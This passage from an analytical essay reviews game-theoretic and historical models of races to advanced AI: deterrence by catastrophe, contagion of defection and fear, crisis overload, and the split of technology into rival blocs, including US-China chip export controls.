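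The comparison between leading and following leaves out the possibility that neither country deploys. In the example with D at 100, each country would then get 0, which is better than losing 10, so a country that expected its rival to hold back would hold back too. Tan excludes this possibility, arguing that the race is already under way, which makes the rival's acceleration "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". The result therefore assumes that the rival will deploy regardless.

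Tan's contrast with nuclear deterrence shows that a catastrophe deters a country if it can avoid the catastrophe by waiting. In a nuclear standoff, a country that does not strike survives, so waiting is worth about 0 instead of −(1 − π)D. The prize needed to justify a first strike is then [I + (1 − π)D]/π, which does rise with the cost of catastrophe. With the same numbers, it comes to 120 and 1,020, as for a country with no rival.

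Tan's model also leaves out a reason to wait because it treats deployment as a single act. The chance of a safe system rises with the time spent on safety research, so both countries would be safer if both waited. But each country compares leading with following at the same moment and with the same chance of safety, so it doesn't count the safety it might gain by causing a delay. Firms that can adjust their speed, by contrast, have many chances to slow down, see whether the rival follows, and speed up again if it does not.

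Tan proposes to change the payoffs instead. A liability for unsafe deployment that only the leader had to pay would not cancel out when the leader compared its options. A liability of 2D would make the leader weigh the harm to both countries, but no country could put up twice the cost of global ruin as collateral. Sharing the prize is more practical. In the example with D at 100, guaranteeing the follower about 45 per cent of the prize would delay deployment until it was worthwhile for both countries combined.

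### When restraint lowers the danger

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, models a race in which the shared danger may or may not deter the racers. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B, so the first-mover advantage is A − B. Countries moving at the same pace have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose c when AGI arrives.

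Accelerating raises a country's chance of winning by 0.5 − x, whatever its rival does, so the gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B). With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, that is 16. The table shows what one country can expect at three levels of the shared cost.

| Shared cost c | Both at baseline | Accelerating alone | At baseline against an accelerating rival | Both accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 66 | 34 | 50 |
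| 30 | 60 | 46 | 14 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 60 | −924 | −956 | −940 |

When c is 10, accelerating is better against either kind of rival, although both countries would be better off at baseline. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is above 16, a country with a restrained rival (the left-hand half of the table) does better to stay restrained, because it suffers c only if it accelerates. Mutual restraint then becomes an equilibrium, and the dilemma turns into a coordination game. Against an accelerating rival (the right-hand half), a country suffers c whatever it does, so c cancels out, as in Tan's model, and accelerating remains better by 16 even when c is 1,000.

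Abraham and colleagues also let the game continue over many rounds, with some chance that AGI arrives in each. Countries can then punish a rival's acceleration by accelerating permanently themselves. Suppose that the pace does not affect what countries earn before AGI arrives. A country that accelerates first improves its odds of winning only if AGI arrives in that same round, before its rival can respond, but it bears the shared cost whenever AGI arrives. With c at 10, where the one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma, countries can sustain restraint if the chance of AGI arriving in any round is below 62.5 per cent.

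A round in this game is the time a rival needs to notice and respond, so a longer detection lag raises the chance that the race will end before the rival can respond. For the same reason, restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. However, the game does not include gradual slowdowns, because a country can only be at baseline or accelerating.

In the RAND game, a country that holds back alone does not reduce the danger, since one accelerating country is enough to cause it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that holding back alone does reduce the danger. In their model, two states each choose between observing a moratorium and racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly every field. The risk of catastrophe is 15 per cent if a racing state wins, a figure they base on expert surveys,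 and zero if a pausing state wins.

When two equally capable states compete in a winner-takes-all contest that the more capable side usually wins, a state that pauses while its rival races still wins about 18 per cent of the time under the model's formulas. Its pause reduces the overall risk of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 per cent. If catastrophe costs less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, both states race. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, a joint moratorium and a joint race are both equilibria. Above about 8.9 times, each state does better to pause whatever the other does, a situation that never occurs in the RAND game.

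That upper threshold depends on what a pause means. Roussel and colleagues treat pausing as racing with a handicap, so a state that pauses can still come first. If a moratorium stopped development and gave up all chance of winning, one state pausing alone would no longer reduce the danger, and the upper threshold would disappear. Their result is therefore more convincing for a state that puts much more effort into safety than it is for a state that stops development.

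When the states are unequal, the stronger one may pause while the weaker one races. If the leader would win 95 per cent of races run at equal speed, it prefers to pause however small the harm from a catastrophe. The weaker state can raise its chance of winning from 5 to about 19 per cent by racing while the leader pauses, and it will do so unless the harm from a catastrophe would be more than about 3.9 times the value of a safe win.

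### Which act is irreversible

An irreversible choice can also help, so irreversibility alone does not explain Tan's pessimism. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026), which preceded their model of adjustable speed, studies two firms that advance at full speed until they stop. A firm that has stopped cannot resume. The danger exists only while the frontier is moving, so if both stop, both are safe and keep the profits from what they have built.

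If stopping is permanent and each firm sees at once when the other stops, competition can push the frontier only to a certain point. At that point, a firm whose rival had already stopped would stop too, because the extra profit from continuing would no longer justify the risk. A firm that stops there therefore knows that its rival will see it and also stop, since the rival need not worry that the first firm will resume. If firms could resume, this argument would fail, and the threat of resuming could sustain a race beyond this point or help firms stop well before it.

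The argument also holds only if the danger stops when the race does. Fudenberg and Koh consider a hazard that persists at the level the frontier has reached. In that case, a firm would weigh the gain from going further against only the increase in the hazard, and the more danger it already faced, the less that increase would matter to it.

Suppose one more step would raise a firm's profit by 10 per cent and the hazard by one percentage point a year, and the firm discounts the future at 5 per cent a year. With no existing hazard, its current profit stream is worth 20 years of profit, and the step would reduce that to about 18.3. If it already faces a hazard of 15 per cent a year, its profit stream is worth only 5 years of profit, and the step would raise that to about 5.2. The firm already in danger therefore takes the step, because it has little future profit to lose. A greater existing danger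 prolongs this race even though nothing cancels out and the rival does nothing.

Whether a disaster deters a racer therefore depends on how much of it the racer can still avoid by holding back. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a pacing firm avoids the whole disaster if its rival also paces. The follower in Tan's model avoids none of it, and a firm that already faces a large permanent hazard avoids only the latest addition to that hazard.

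### The number of racers

All these models have two racers. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study how the number of firms affects the danger when each must divide its resources between speed and safety. Speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays the firm. If the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI is more dangerous when it comes.

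Their model also has a critical market size, below which a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI. Above that size, firms still race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value, much as countries do in Tan's suicide region. Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less risky once it arrives depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. A limit on computing power, for example, could therefore make AGI safer in one market and more dangerous in another. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, commitment devices and a cautious public developer can each help in some environments.

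*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates two reasons why an additional lab strengthens the incentive to race when the industry's total hazard is fixed. Each of N labs is responsible for one Nth of the hazard and takes only that share into account, so the share shrinks as labs are added. Each lab also gains another rival whose prize it can take. If every lab instead adds a fixed hazard of its own, the part of the incentive that comes from rivals' prizes can weaken as labs are added, and in one case it peaks at three labs. Total risk may still increase because more labs are creating it, as it did in the calibrated cases with one to five labs.

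Some forms of restraint do not get harder as more racers join. In *Racing to Ruin*, the argument for stopping works with any number of firms as long as all of them see every stop, because each firm that stops knows the rest will follow one by one. This condition is hard to meet when there are many firms. A single firm that hides its progress or does not mind the danger is enough to break the chain of stops.

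### What racers believe about each other

The RAND game has two equilibria once the shared cost, c, exceeds 16, so a country's best choice depends on the probability, q, that it assigns to its rival holding back. Compared with accelerating, holding back gains the country c − 16 if the rival also holds back and loses it 16 if the rival accelerates, so holding back is better when q is greater than 16/c. If the shared cost is 20, the country must be more than 80 per cent confident that its rival will hold back. That threshold falls to about 53 per cent at a shared cost of 30 and to 1.6 per cent at 1,000.

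A larger catastrophe deters racers in the sense that each country needs less trust in its rival to hold back. Tan's cancellation holds only when q is zero. But the trust required never reaches zero, so no catastrophe, however terrible, would restrain a country certain that its rival will accelerate. Talk of catastrophe also doesn't help if it persuades each side that the other is desperate to get there first.

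Doubts about a rival's judgment can be as damaging as doubts about its intentions. In another version of the *Racing to Ruin* model, each firm is either rational or never stops, and firms learn only after a delay that a rival has stopped. If firms have little trust that their rivals are rational, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. With moderate trust, there are equilibria in which rational firms all stop at once and others in which they never stop. With high trust, a rational firm is willing to stop first, and two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. When the odds that a rival is rational are twice the threshold for high trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most one in four.

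Quicker news does not always help these firms, unlike those in the model with adjustable speed. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the danger is so severe that even an 8 per cent chance of facing a rational rival can support restraint. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 time units on average, rational firms can stop together at the start in equilibrium. If the average delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, each firm would rather race on until it sees that its rival has stopped, so neither stops and every equilibrium ends in disaster. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the average delay is below about 0.56 units. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore destroy an existing understanding between rivals and leave no equilibrium that avoids disaster.

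A race in progress is therefore weak evidence about whether restraint could last. At a hazard of 0.9 in the example with adjustable speed, two firms will race if each expects the other to race, but firms with the same technology, profits and fear of disaster could pace indefinitely if each expected the other to pace. An observer who measured everything except those expectations could not predict whether the firms would race or pace, and the theory alone does not determine what people will expect.

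## How one actor's move or failure spreads to others

Two racers may both hold back if each expects the other to. In a larger field, one defection can change what the others expect, and that change in expectations can spread from firm to firm until nobody holds back. Fear and technical failure can also spread between actors. Even without spreading, crises can pile up if they arrive faster than anyone can settle them.

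### How a choice spreads

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. One person has a threshold of 0, another 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and those two bring in the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, someone would still break a window, but nobody would be willing to be second, so the riot would end with one rioter.

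The same arithmetic would apply to 100 firms that each run a costly safety test and drop it once enough rivals have done so. If the firms' thresholds range from 0 to 99 rivals, every firm drops the test. Raising one firm's threshold from 1 to 2 would leave 99 firms testing, whereas raising another's from 60 to 61 would stop the process only after 60 firms had dropped the test. A regulator who could raise only one firm's threshold would therefore do best to pick a firm that would otherwise drop the test early.

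So nearly identical groups can end very differently, and Granovetter warned against inferring motives from the outcome. A newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, though the crowds differ by one person. Similarly, an industry that has abandoned testing may contain many firms that would have kept testing if one rival had done so a little longer.

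This sensitivity also appears when thresholds are not evenly spaced. If r is the share of people who have joined so far, the share in the next round is F(r), the proportion whose thresholds are at or below r. The process stops where F(r) = r. Granovetter tried a bell-shaped distribution of thresholds with an average of 25. When the standard deviation was just under 12.2, about six people rioted, and when it was just over 12.2, nearly all of them did. Chance differences in who is in the crowd have a similar effect. If every threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common in a city, about half of all random crowds of 100 people from that city will produce one rioter or none.

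Real people do not follow their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let people act against their thresholds 3 per cent of the time on average, and also let rioters drop out. They simulated groups of 100 at Granovetter's critical point. Without errors, nearly everyone rioted in a quarter of the groups, but not in the rest. With errors, every group ended in a full riot, usually within 25 rounds. But in groups of ten, the outcome was nearly as unpredictable with errors as without them.

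In a large industry, a gap in the thresholds protects testing only until a few firms skip the test by mistake or on a whim. The number skipping then reaches the next threshold, and more firms follow. A race among a handful of firms is closer to the groups of ten, where the outcome can depend on who happens to take part.

Which rivals a firm watches also matters. Suppose a firm drops its test once 20 per cent of the rivals it watches have done so. If it watches five rivals, one defection is enough, but if it watches twenty, it takes four. When people in Granovetter's simulations gave more weight to their friends than to strangers, the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99 usually ended with a single rioter.

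### How fear spreads

Granovetter's rioters respond to what others have already done, but fear can spread before anyone has acted, because each side also worries about what the other fears. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, model two countries that decide at the same time whether to arm. Each knows its own cost of arming but not its rival's. A country that stays unarmed while its rival arms suffers a loss d, and a country that arms alone makes a small gain m. A country whose cost is below m does better by arming whatever its rival does, so it always arms. Every other country would prefer that neither side armed, but would arm if it expected its rival to.

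Suppose that every cost between 0 and 10 is equally likely, that d is 12 and that m is 0.5. Then 5 per cent of countries are committed to arming. If p is the chance that the rival arms, arming is worthwhile for any country with a cost below

0.5 + 11.5p

With p at 5 per cent, this limit is 1.075. A country with a cost of 1 therefore arms, although it would much rather that neither side did. That means 10.75 per cent of countries will arm, which raises the limit to 1.74. After nine such rounds of reasoning, every country arms. Yet in 90 per cent of pairs, neither country is committed to arming, and both would be better off if neither armed.

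If fewer countries are committed, the fear takes more rounds to spread but still reaches everyone. Baliga and Sjöström prove that this happens if, at every cost c, the share of countries with lower costs, multiplied by d, is at least c. They call this the multiplier condition. It fails if few countries have low costs. Suppose 5 per cent are committed as before, but the others have costs between 5 and 10. The 5 per cent risk justifies arming only for costs up to 1.075. No other country has a cost that low, so the fear need not spread across this gap, which is the same kind that stopped the riot.

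Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which talk between rival countries is informative even though it is free and binds nobody. Every country still has a reason to sound peaceful, because it wants its rival to stay unarmed. Each country announces that it is a dove or a hawk. Those with the lowest costs of arming say "dove" so that they can arm against a trusting rival, and those with high costs say "dove" and mean it. Countries with fairly low costs care most about matching what their rival does, so they say "hawk", which removes any doubt about what will follow. If both say "hawk", neither arms, but if one says "hawk" and the other says "dove", both arm. If both say "dove", only those with the lowest costs arm.

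This works because it removes the fairly low-cost countries from the group that says "dove", which leaves a gap in that group. The paper's formulas give the following results for the example.

| Share committed to arming | Rounds before every country arms, without talk | Chance that neither arms, without talk | Chance that neither arms, with talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | 0 | 43% |
| 0.5% | 20 | 0 | 71% |
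| 0.05% | 32 | 0 | 89% |

These results hold if both sides treat the messages as meaningful, but there is always another equilibrium in which both ignore the messages and arm. A side that claims to be a dove can also be lying. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Hitler, who in 1935 agreed to limit the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British one without intending to comply. Talk is useless in a prisoner's dilemma, so in the RAND game it could help only when the shared loss from acceleration was large enough to turn the game into a coordination game.

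### Spirals that end by themselves

The fear in that model cannot fade, because the countries choose only once. *Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014) models two groups that meet repeatedly. Each group may be peaceful or truly hostile, and sends a new representative to each meeting. The representative sees only the other side's latest action, and sometimes misreads a peaceful action as hostile. A peaceful group that thinks it is under attack responds with hostility, the other side takes this as evidence that the group is hostile, and a spiral of conflict begins.

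The spiral ends because hostility gradually becomes worse evidence. Let h be the initial probability that the other group is truly hostile and e the chance of a misreading. A representative who sees hostility in round t believes that the other group is truly hostile with probability

h / [h + (1 − h)(1 − (1 − e)^t)]

Suppose the prior chance that the other group is hostile (h) is 10 per cent, and the chance of misreading a friendly action as hostile (e) is 5 per cent. If a peaceful group sees a hostile action in the first round, the chance that the other group really is hostile is 69 per cent. By the sixth round of conflict it is below 30 per cent, because a mistake in any of the six rounds could have started the conflict. If peace is worth 1 to each side, conflict 0 and being caught off guard −2, that is low enough for a peaceful group to risk a friendly action. If the other group is also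 peaceful, cooperation resumes until the next misreading.

Better intelligence reduces hostility only modestly. In this example, two peaceful groups see hostility in about 16 per cent of rounds. If misreadings become five times rarer, spirals start less often, but hostility is then stronger evidence that the other group is truly hostile, so a group waits until round 26 before it tries peace. The share of rounds with hostility drops only to about 12 per cent, and even rarer misreadings hardly lower it further. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that conflict becomes negligible if both misreadings and truly hostile groups become very rare.

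Acemoglu and Wolitzky point to the conflicts in Northern Ireland and between France and Germany, which ended after long periods of distrust. These cases fit the model but do not test it, since other explanations would also fit. The model also depends on limited memory, because a group that knew its own action had started the trouble would try to correct the mistake at once. They note that a rival model by Rohner, Thoenig and Zilibotti, in which information accumulates, produces either permanent peace or permanent war.

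Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, distinguish temporary spirals from traps, which never end, and cycles, in which spirals recur between long periods of peace. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025), in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, add a private message of reassurance that requires some sacrifice to send. If the sacrifice is too small, hostile groups imitate the message, and if it is too large, nobody sends it. Between these extremes, the message makes conflicts start less often but does not shorten them. Publicity may decide which pattern occurs, because if messages sometimes leak, a publicly known success can lock in peace and a publicly known failure can lock in distrust.

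This kind of spiral can end only if both sides survive long enough to try again. A technology race that risks an irreversible disaster might cause one before the sixth round.

### How failure spreads

Failures can spread even if nobody changes their mind. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives the example of a power cut that takes down the internet, which then causes more power cuts. This is a cascade, because each failure causes the next. The paper also warns about defects in foundation models, the general-purpose AI models on which many products run. If one defect makes all those products fail at once, the failures have a common cause and are not a cascade. Cutting the links between the products would stop a cascade, but it would not fix a defect they already share.

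More links do not always make a cascade worse. Suppose each of ten firms can absorb a loss of 10. A firm that loses more than 10 fails and passes the excess on in equal parts to the firms it does business with. The table shows how many firms fail after one of them suffers an initial loss.

| Initial loss | Each firm passes losses to one neighbour, in a ring | Two separate groups of five | All ten firms share losses |
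|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 75 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| 105 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

Densely linked firms absorb small shocks but spread large ones. When all ten firms share losses, an initial loss of 99 brings down only the first firm, because the other nine split the remaining 89. A loss of 101 brings down all ten. A long record of harmless failures is therefore weak evidence that such a field would survive a big one. Firms in separate groups cope worse with medium losses, but a single loss can never bring down more than half of them.

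Whether dense links protect a system also depends on what spreads. A financial loss shrinks as firms absorb it, but a software flaw or a method of attack can reach every system at full strength. In that case, dense links add danger and offer no protection. This may be why Kolt and colleagues say simply that greater interconnection makes AI risks more likely to spread. They offer little direct evidence of AI cascades, and say only that these could arise and perhaps already do. Speed makes a cascade harder to stop, as in the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading helped drive share prices down within minutes.

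### Crises that pile up

Crises can overwhelm institutions even if none of them causes another. In the simplest queue model, crises arrive at random and institutions settle them one at a time, taking a random time over each. If A crises arrive in an average year and institutions can settle C, the average number open is

A / (C − A)

Suppose institutions can settle 10 problems a year. If 5 arrive each year, 1 is open on average. If 8 arrive, 4 are open, and if 9 arrive, 9 are open. At 10 or more, there is no stable average and the backlog tends to grow, by about 2 a year if 12 arrive.

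The numbers are only an illustration. Real crises differ greatly in size, and governments can work on several at once, as the authorities did in the first section's example of rolling crises. But staff, money and political attention are limited, and the model shows why trouble can come suddenly. Going from eight crises a year to nine adds 5 to the average number open, while going from five to six adds only 0.5. Delays grow the same way. Each crisis takes about five weeks of work, but when nine arrive each year, the average crisis stays open for a year.

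Contagion and overload can also combine. If each crisis directly causes half a further crisis on average (a branching ratio of 0.5), then 5 unrelated crises a year lead to a total of 10, and institutions that could easily have coped with the original 5 can fall behind.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a more dangerous form of overload, in which crises also weaken the capacity to deal with them. Its accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions could wear down economies, governments and public trust until a modest shock caused a collapse from which humanity could not recover. Most discussion of existential risk from AI instead concerns a single decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In the paper's imagined 2040, manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and mass unemployment make one another worse, though none of them would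 be an existential catastrophe alone.

A small change to the queue model shows how this could happen. Suppose each open crisis exhausts staff and trust enough to lower yearly capacity by 0.5. If 5 crises arrive each year, institutions tend to recover as long as fewer than 10 are open. Above 10, capacity falls below 5, so the backlog grows and lowers capacity further. If 9 arrive each year, the threshold is only 2 open crises. A society under heavier strain therefore needs a much smaller shock to start this cycle, as Kasirzadeh argues.

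However, the 2040 scenario is a thought experiment, not an estimate of how likely such a collapse is. Societies have also lived through wars and depressions without losing the ability to recover. Still, Kasirzadeh's argument establishes that we cannot rule out a catastrophe just because each disruption is small. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, count accumulation among the dangers that a race increases, because rapid development leaves societies less time to adapt. In the queue model, a race could both raise the number of crises and leave less time to add capacity.

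### When incidents become normal

Brian Jackson of RAND applies similar reasoning to ordinary competition. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (July 2026), he argues that damaging AI incidents may become a lasting feature of economic and political life. He draws on *Normal Accidents*, in which the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and leave little time to correct an error. Companies are now adding AI agents to many such systems. A 2026 Deloitte survey of firms already using AI found that only one in five had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

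Jackson concludes that countries and firms should compete over the benefits of AI that remain after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. In the best of four scenarios, incidents are mostly small and local. In the worst, incidents spread so widely that the harm far exceeds the benefits of AI, even for actors that did not cause them. In between, a country that loses the race to develop advanced AI could still end up better off than the winner because it handles incidents better.

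Suppose AI brings the winner benefits of 100 a year and costs of 97, while a more resilient runner-up gets the same benefits at 5 per cent lower costs, or 92.15. If the winner starts five years earlier, it builds a lead of 15 in net benefits, but the runner-up then gains 4.85 a year on it and catches up in about three years. If the winner's costs were only 20, its five-year lead would be 400, and the runner-up would gain only 1 a year, so catching up would take 400 years. Jackson's runner-up therefore wins only if the costs of AI are close to or greater than its benefits.

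There is little sign yet of one actor's failure spreading to others. Jackson reports that the costs of incidents so far have been fairly modest and have fallen mostly on the people and organisations that caused them. So the case for preparing rests mainly on Perrow's theory and on how fast firms are deploying agents.

### Whether institutions learn fast enough

An obvious objection is that capacity can grow, since institutions learn from each crisis, hire people and write better rules. Jackson accepts part of this, and says that small incidents may be a good sign because they show that learning is under way. Late adopters can also learn from others' mistakes.

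In the queue model, the backlog depends on how fast institutions' capacity to settle crises grows relative to the number of crises. Suppose 9 crises arrive in the first year and institutions can settle 10. If both numbers grow by 10 per cent a year, the average number of open crises stays at about 9 and each takes less time to settle. If crises grow by 10 per cent a year but capacity grows by only 5 per cent, crises will be arriving faster than institutions can settle them in a little over two years.

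Learning is likely to keep up with incidents when they are frequent, small and alike. A firm that has seen ten agents delete files can restrict what the eleventh can delete. Learning is harder when each failure comes from a new combination of systems, the kind of failure Perrow's theory predicts. An overloaded institution may also be too busy responding to new crises to study earlier ones.

Kolt and colleagues recommend rules that regulators can revise as they learn, as environmental agencies do. But they point out that by the time regulators understand a harm, it may be too late to prevent it, just as closing a border does little once a disease has spread. Institutions can also lose capacity, as in the United States, which imposed reporting requirements on AI developers by executive order in October 2023, before President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

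## Races that divide the field into separate blocs

Institutions that cannot keep up with crises can at least try to stop them from spreading. In the loss-sharing example, dividing ten firms into two groups meant that no single loss could bring down more than half of them. Governments also divide a field because a rival that supplies something essential might stop supplying it. The drawback is that two small systems are usually worth less to their users than one large one. Yet a split can last even when everyone would gain from a common system.

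### Why a split can last

Suppose there are 100 users, 50 in each of two rival blocs. A system such as a payment network is worth 1 to each user for every user it has. If all 100 share one system, each gets 100 but loses an amount d from depending on a rival who may cut off supply. If each bloc runs its own system, each user gets 50 and depends on no rival. Two systems are better for everyone once d exceeds 50.

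When d is 20, sharing is worth 80 to each user, but the blocs may still stay apart. A user who moves alone to the other bloc's system gets 51 − 20 = 31, compared with 50 for staying. Ten users would have to move at a loss before the eleventh gained by moving. The split is a stable equilibrium because any user who moves alone does better by going back.

A government could avoid this problem by moving its whole bloc at once. But d may not stay at 20, because whoever controls the shared system can demand more once others rely on it.

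### Coercion and withdrawal

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models this problem with one hegemon, a country that controls a system others want to use. Its main example is the United States and financial services. Other governments move first, by taxing or subsidising the systems their own firms use. The hegemon then tells each foreign firm to accept its demands or lose access. It may demand that the firm pay it money or use less of its home country's alternative. A firm accepts if complying costs it no more than losing access would, so the hegemon can take everything the firm gains from having access.

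Suppose one bloc in the example is the hegemon and all 100 users adopt its system. A foreign user who refused the hegemon's demands would be alone on an abandoned home system and get 1 instead of 100, so the hegemon could demand up to 99. A government that foresees this keeps its users at home, where each gets 50. In the simplest version of the model, every foreign government bans the hegemon's system and subsidises its own, which leaves the hegemon with no power.

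A total ban is an extreme result, as the paper acknowledges, but smaller withdrawals can also trigger one another. Suppose ten countries with 10 users each share a foreign system, and a system's value to each user equals its number of users. Dependence on the foreign system reduces that value by 95 for each user in the first country, 85 in the second and so on down to 5 in the tenth. Each user in the first country gets 100 − 95 = 5 if it stays and 10 if it leaves for its own system, so it leaves. The shared system is then worth only 90, so the second country's payoff per user drops from 15 to 5 and it leaves too. This continues until all ten are on their own, which leaves nine of them worse off than at the start. Clayton and colleagues call this kind of unravelling a "fragmentation doom loop". If the reduction for the first country had been 89, all ten would have stayed.

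The loop depends on four assumptions. The system must become more valuable as more countries use it, and each government must ignore the harm its withdrawal does to the rest. Governments must also protect themselves in advance, because nobody can build a new financial system quickly after losing access to the old one. The hegemon must be unable to make binding commitments.

The hegemon may gain by binding itself, if it can. In the two-bloc example, a credible promise to take no more than 30 would leave each foreign user with 70, more than the 50 it would get at home. The hegemon would then collect 30 from each user instead of nothing. Clayton and colleagues interpret bodies such as the World Trade Organization partly as such promises. They suggest that threats have become more common recently because powerful governments are less committed to the old rules.

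Countries can also protect themselves without leaving. If firms can substitute between suppliers with an elasticity of 3, a supplier whose price rises 1 per cent relative to the others sells about 3 per cent less relative to them. In the kind of production function the paper uses, losing suppliers that account for a share s of spending then multiplies the input's cost by 1/√(1 − s).

| Hegemon's share of spending on the input | Cost of the input after a cut-off |
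|---|---|
| 95% | 4.5 times as high |
| 85% | 2.6 times as high |
| 75% | 2.0 times as high |

The first ten points of diversification help far more than the next ten. A country could therefore gain much of the security that splitting into separate blocs would provide by finding a second source for a few critical inputs.

The model has only one hegemon, but the United States and China can each threaten the other. The paper estimates that American power comes from financial services and Chinese power almost entirely from manufacturing. Each might hold back for fear of retaliation, or each might hurry to become independent first, and a model with one hegemon cannot be used to predict which.

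### A split that ended

American railways were divided for decades without any such fear. Engineers chose the gauge, or distance between the rails, for local lines before anyone expected a national network, and by the Civil War the country had nine gauge regions. *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019) describes the problems this caused. In the 1850s, each break in gauge delayed through freight by a full day while workers moved it between trains. Later, steam hoists lifted the cars onto different wheels, but the mismatched cars had to run slowly and could tip over on curves.

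By the early 1880s, the South was the only large region left with an incompatible gauge. Over 36 hours from 31 May 1886, workers narrowed 13,000 miles of Southern track by three inches. The conversion cost at least $1.2 million, or about $31 million in 2019 money. One railway spent about 1.6 times the annual direct cost of its breaks in gauge, so it could have recovered the money in under two years.

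Most southern railways had not converted earlier because they had little to gain by going first. A railway on the edge of the region would only have moved the break in gauge from one end of its line to the other, and one in the interior would have cut itself off from its neighbours. Two large lines to the Midwest converted alone, in 1881 and 1885, which put pressure on their competitors. The rest agreed on a date through a cartel that already fixed their prices and divided their traffic.

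On shorter routes, the railways' share of freight rose from 40 to 56 per cent, at the expense of steamships. But prices did not fall and total shipments did not grow faster on the routes that benefited most, so the railways seem to have kept the savings. Gross argues that the prospect of keeping them helped to pay for the conversion. The cartel probably explains how so many companies could switch in two days, though it may not have been essential, since other regions had already changed gauge without it.

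### A split that lasted

The Cold War division of Europe was much harder to undo. In 1949, the United States and its allies set up CoCom, a committee to coordinate limits on militarily useful exports to communist countries. Campos, Heid and Timini (2024), in *The economic consequences of geopolitical fragmentation*, estimated the total barrier by comparing trade across the Iron Curtain with trade inside each bloc. The barrier was equivalent to a tariff of 48 per cent in 1951 and about 25 per cent in the 1970s and 1980s. In their simulations, it roughly halved trade between East and West and cost the median Eastern country nearly 1 per cent of consumption a year. These figures cover everything that impeded trade, including central planning and currencies that people could not freely exchange, so export controls account for only part of them.

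The controls also hurt the countries that imposed them. In *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls*, the consultant William Finan estimated that they cost the American economy $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985. Lost sales within the West made up $5.9 billion of this, compared with only $1.4 billion for lost sales to the East, because Western buyers could avoid American paperwork by choosing another supplier. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official whose office oversaw the controls, denounced the study in which the estimate appeared, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports*.

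These costs did not end the split while the rivalry lasted. Campos and colleagues suggest that isolation may have encouraged the Soviet reforms of the 1980s, but their simulations cannot establish that. CoCom closed on 31 March 1994 because its focus on East and West no longer made sense, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded it. The Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Transfer Restraint* reports that British officials had wanted to end CoCom without a replacement. Its members nevertheless agreed to keep applying their existing controls after it closed, as Cupitt and Grillot note in *COCOM is Dead, Long Live COCOM*.

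In the two-bloc example's terms, d was close to zero for the Southern railways, which needed only a way to switch together. It was high for the Cold War blocs, and the main institution of their split outlasted the rivalry by only a few years. A division that began by accident may therefore end once its members can coordinate, but one that began in fear will probably not end until the fear subsides.

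### American chips and Chinese models

The United States and China are now dividing the supply of AI chips, though not steadily or completely. In 2025, the American government allowed Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to sell China a version of its Hopper chips. Nvidia had made the first shipments by August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). By November, it had stopped shipping them even though it still had approval (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*). In the previous quarter, it had sold China $2.4 billion worth, about 2 per cent of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue, and its next forecast excluded such sales.

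Measured by direct sales, the American and Chinese AI industries are almost separate. But China depends on American chips more than those sales suggest, because Chinese companies also train models in data centres in countries such as Thailand and Malaysia. American officials tried to close this route on 16 November 2026 (*US to curb China's access to AI chips*, AsiaOne, 2026). Shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, unless they go to American companies' data centres. Foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue. Officials had not enforced an earlier rule since early 2025, and in that time billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used.

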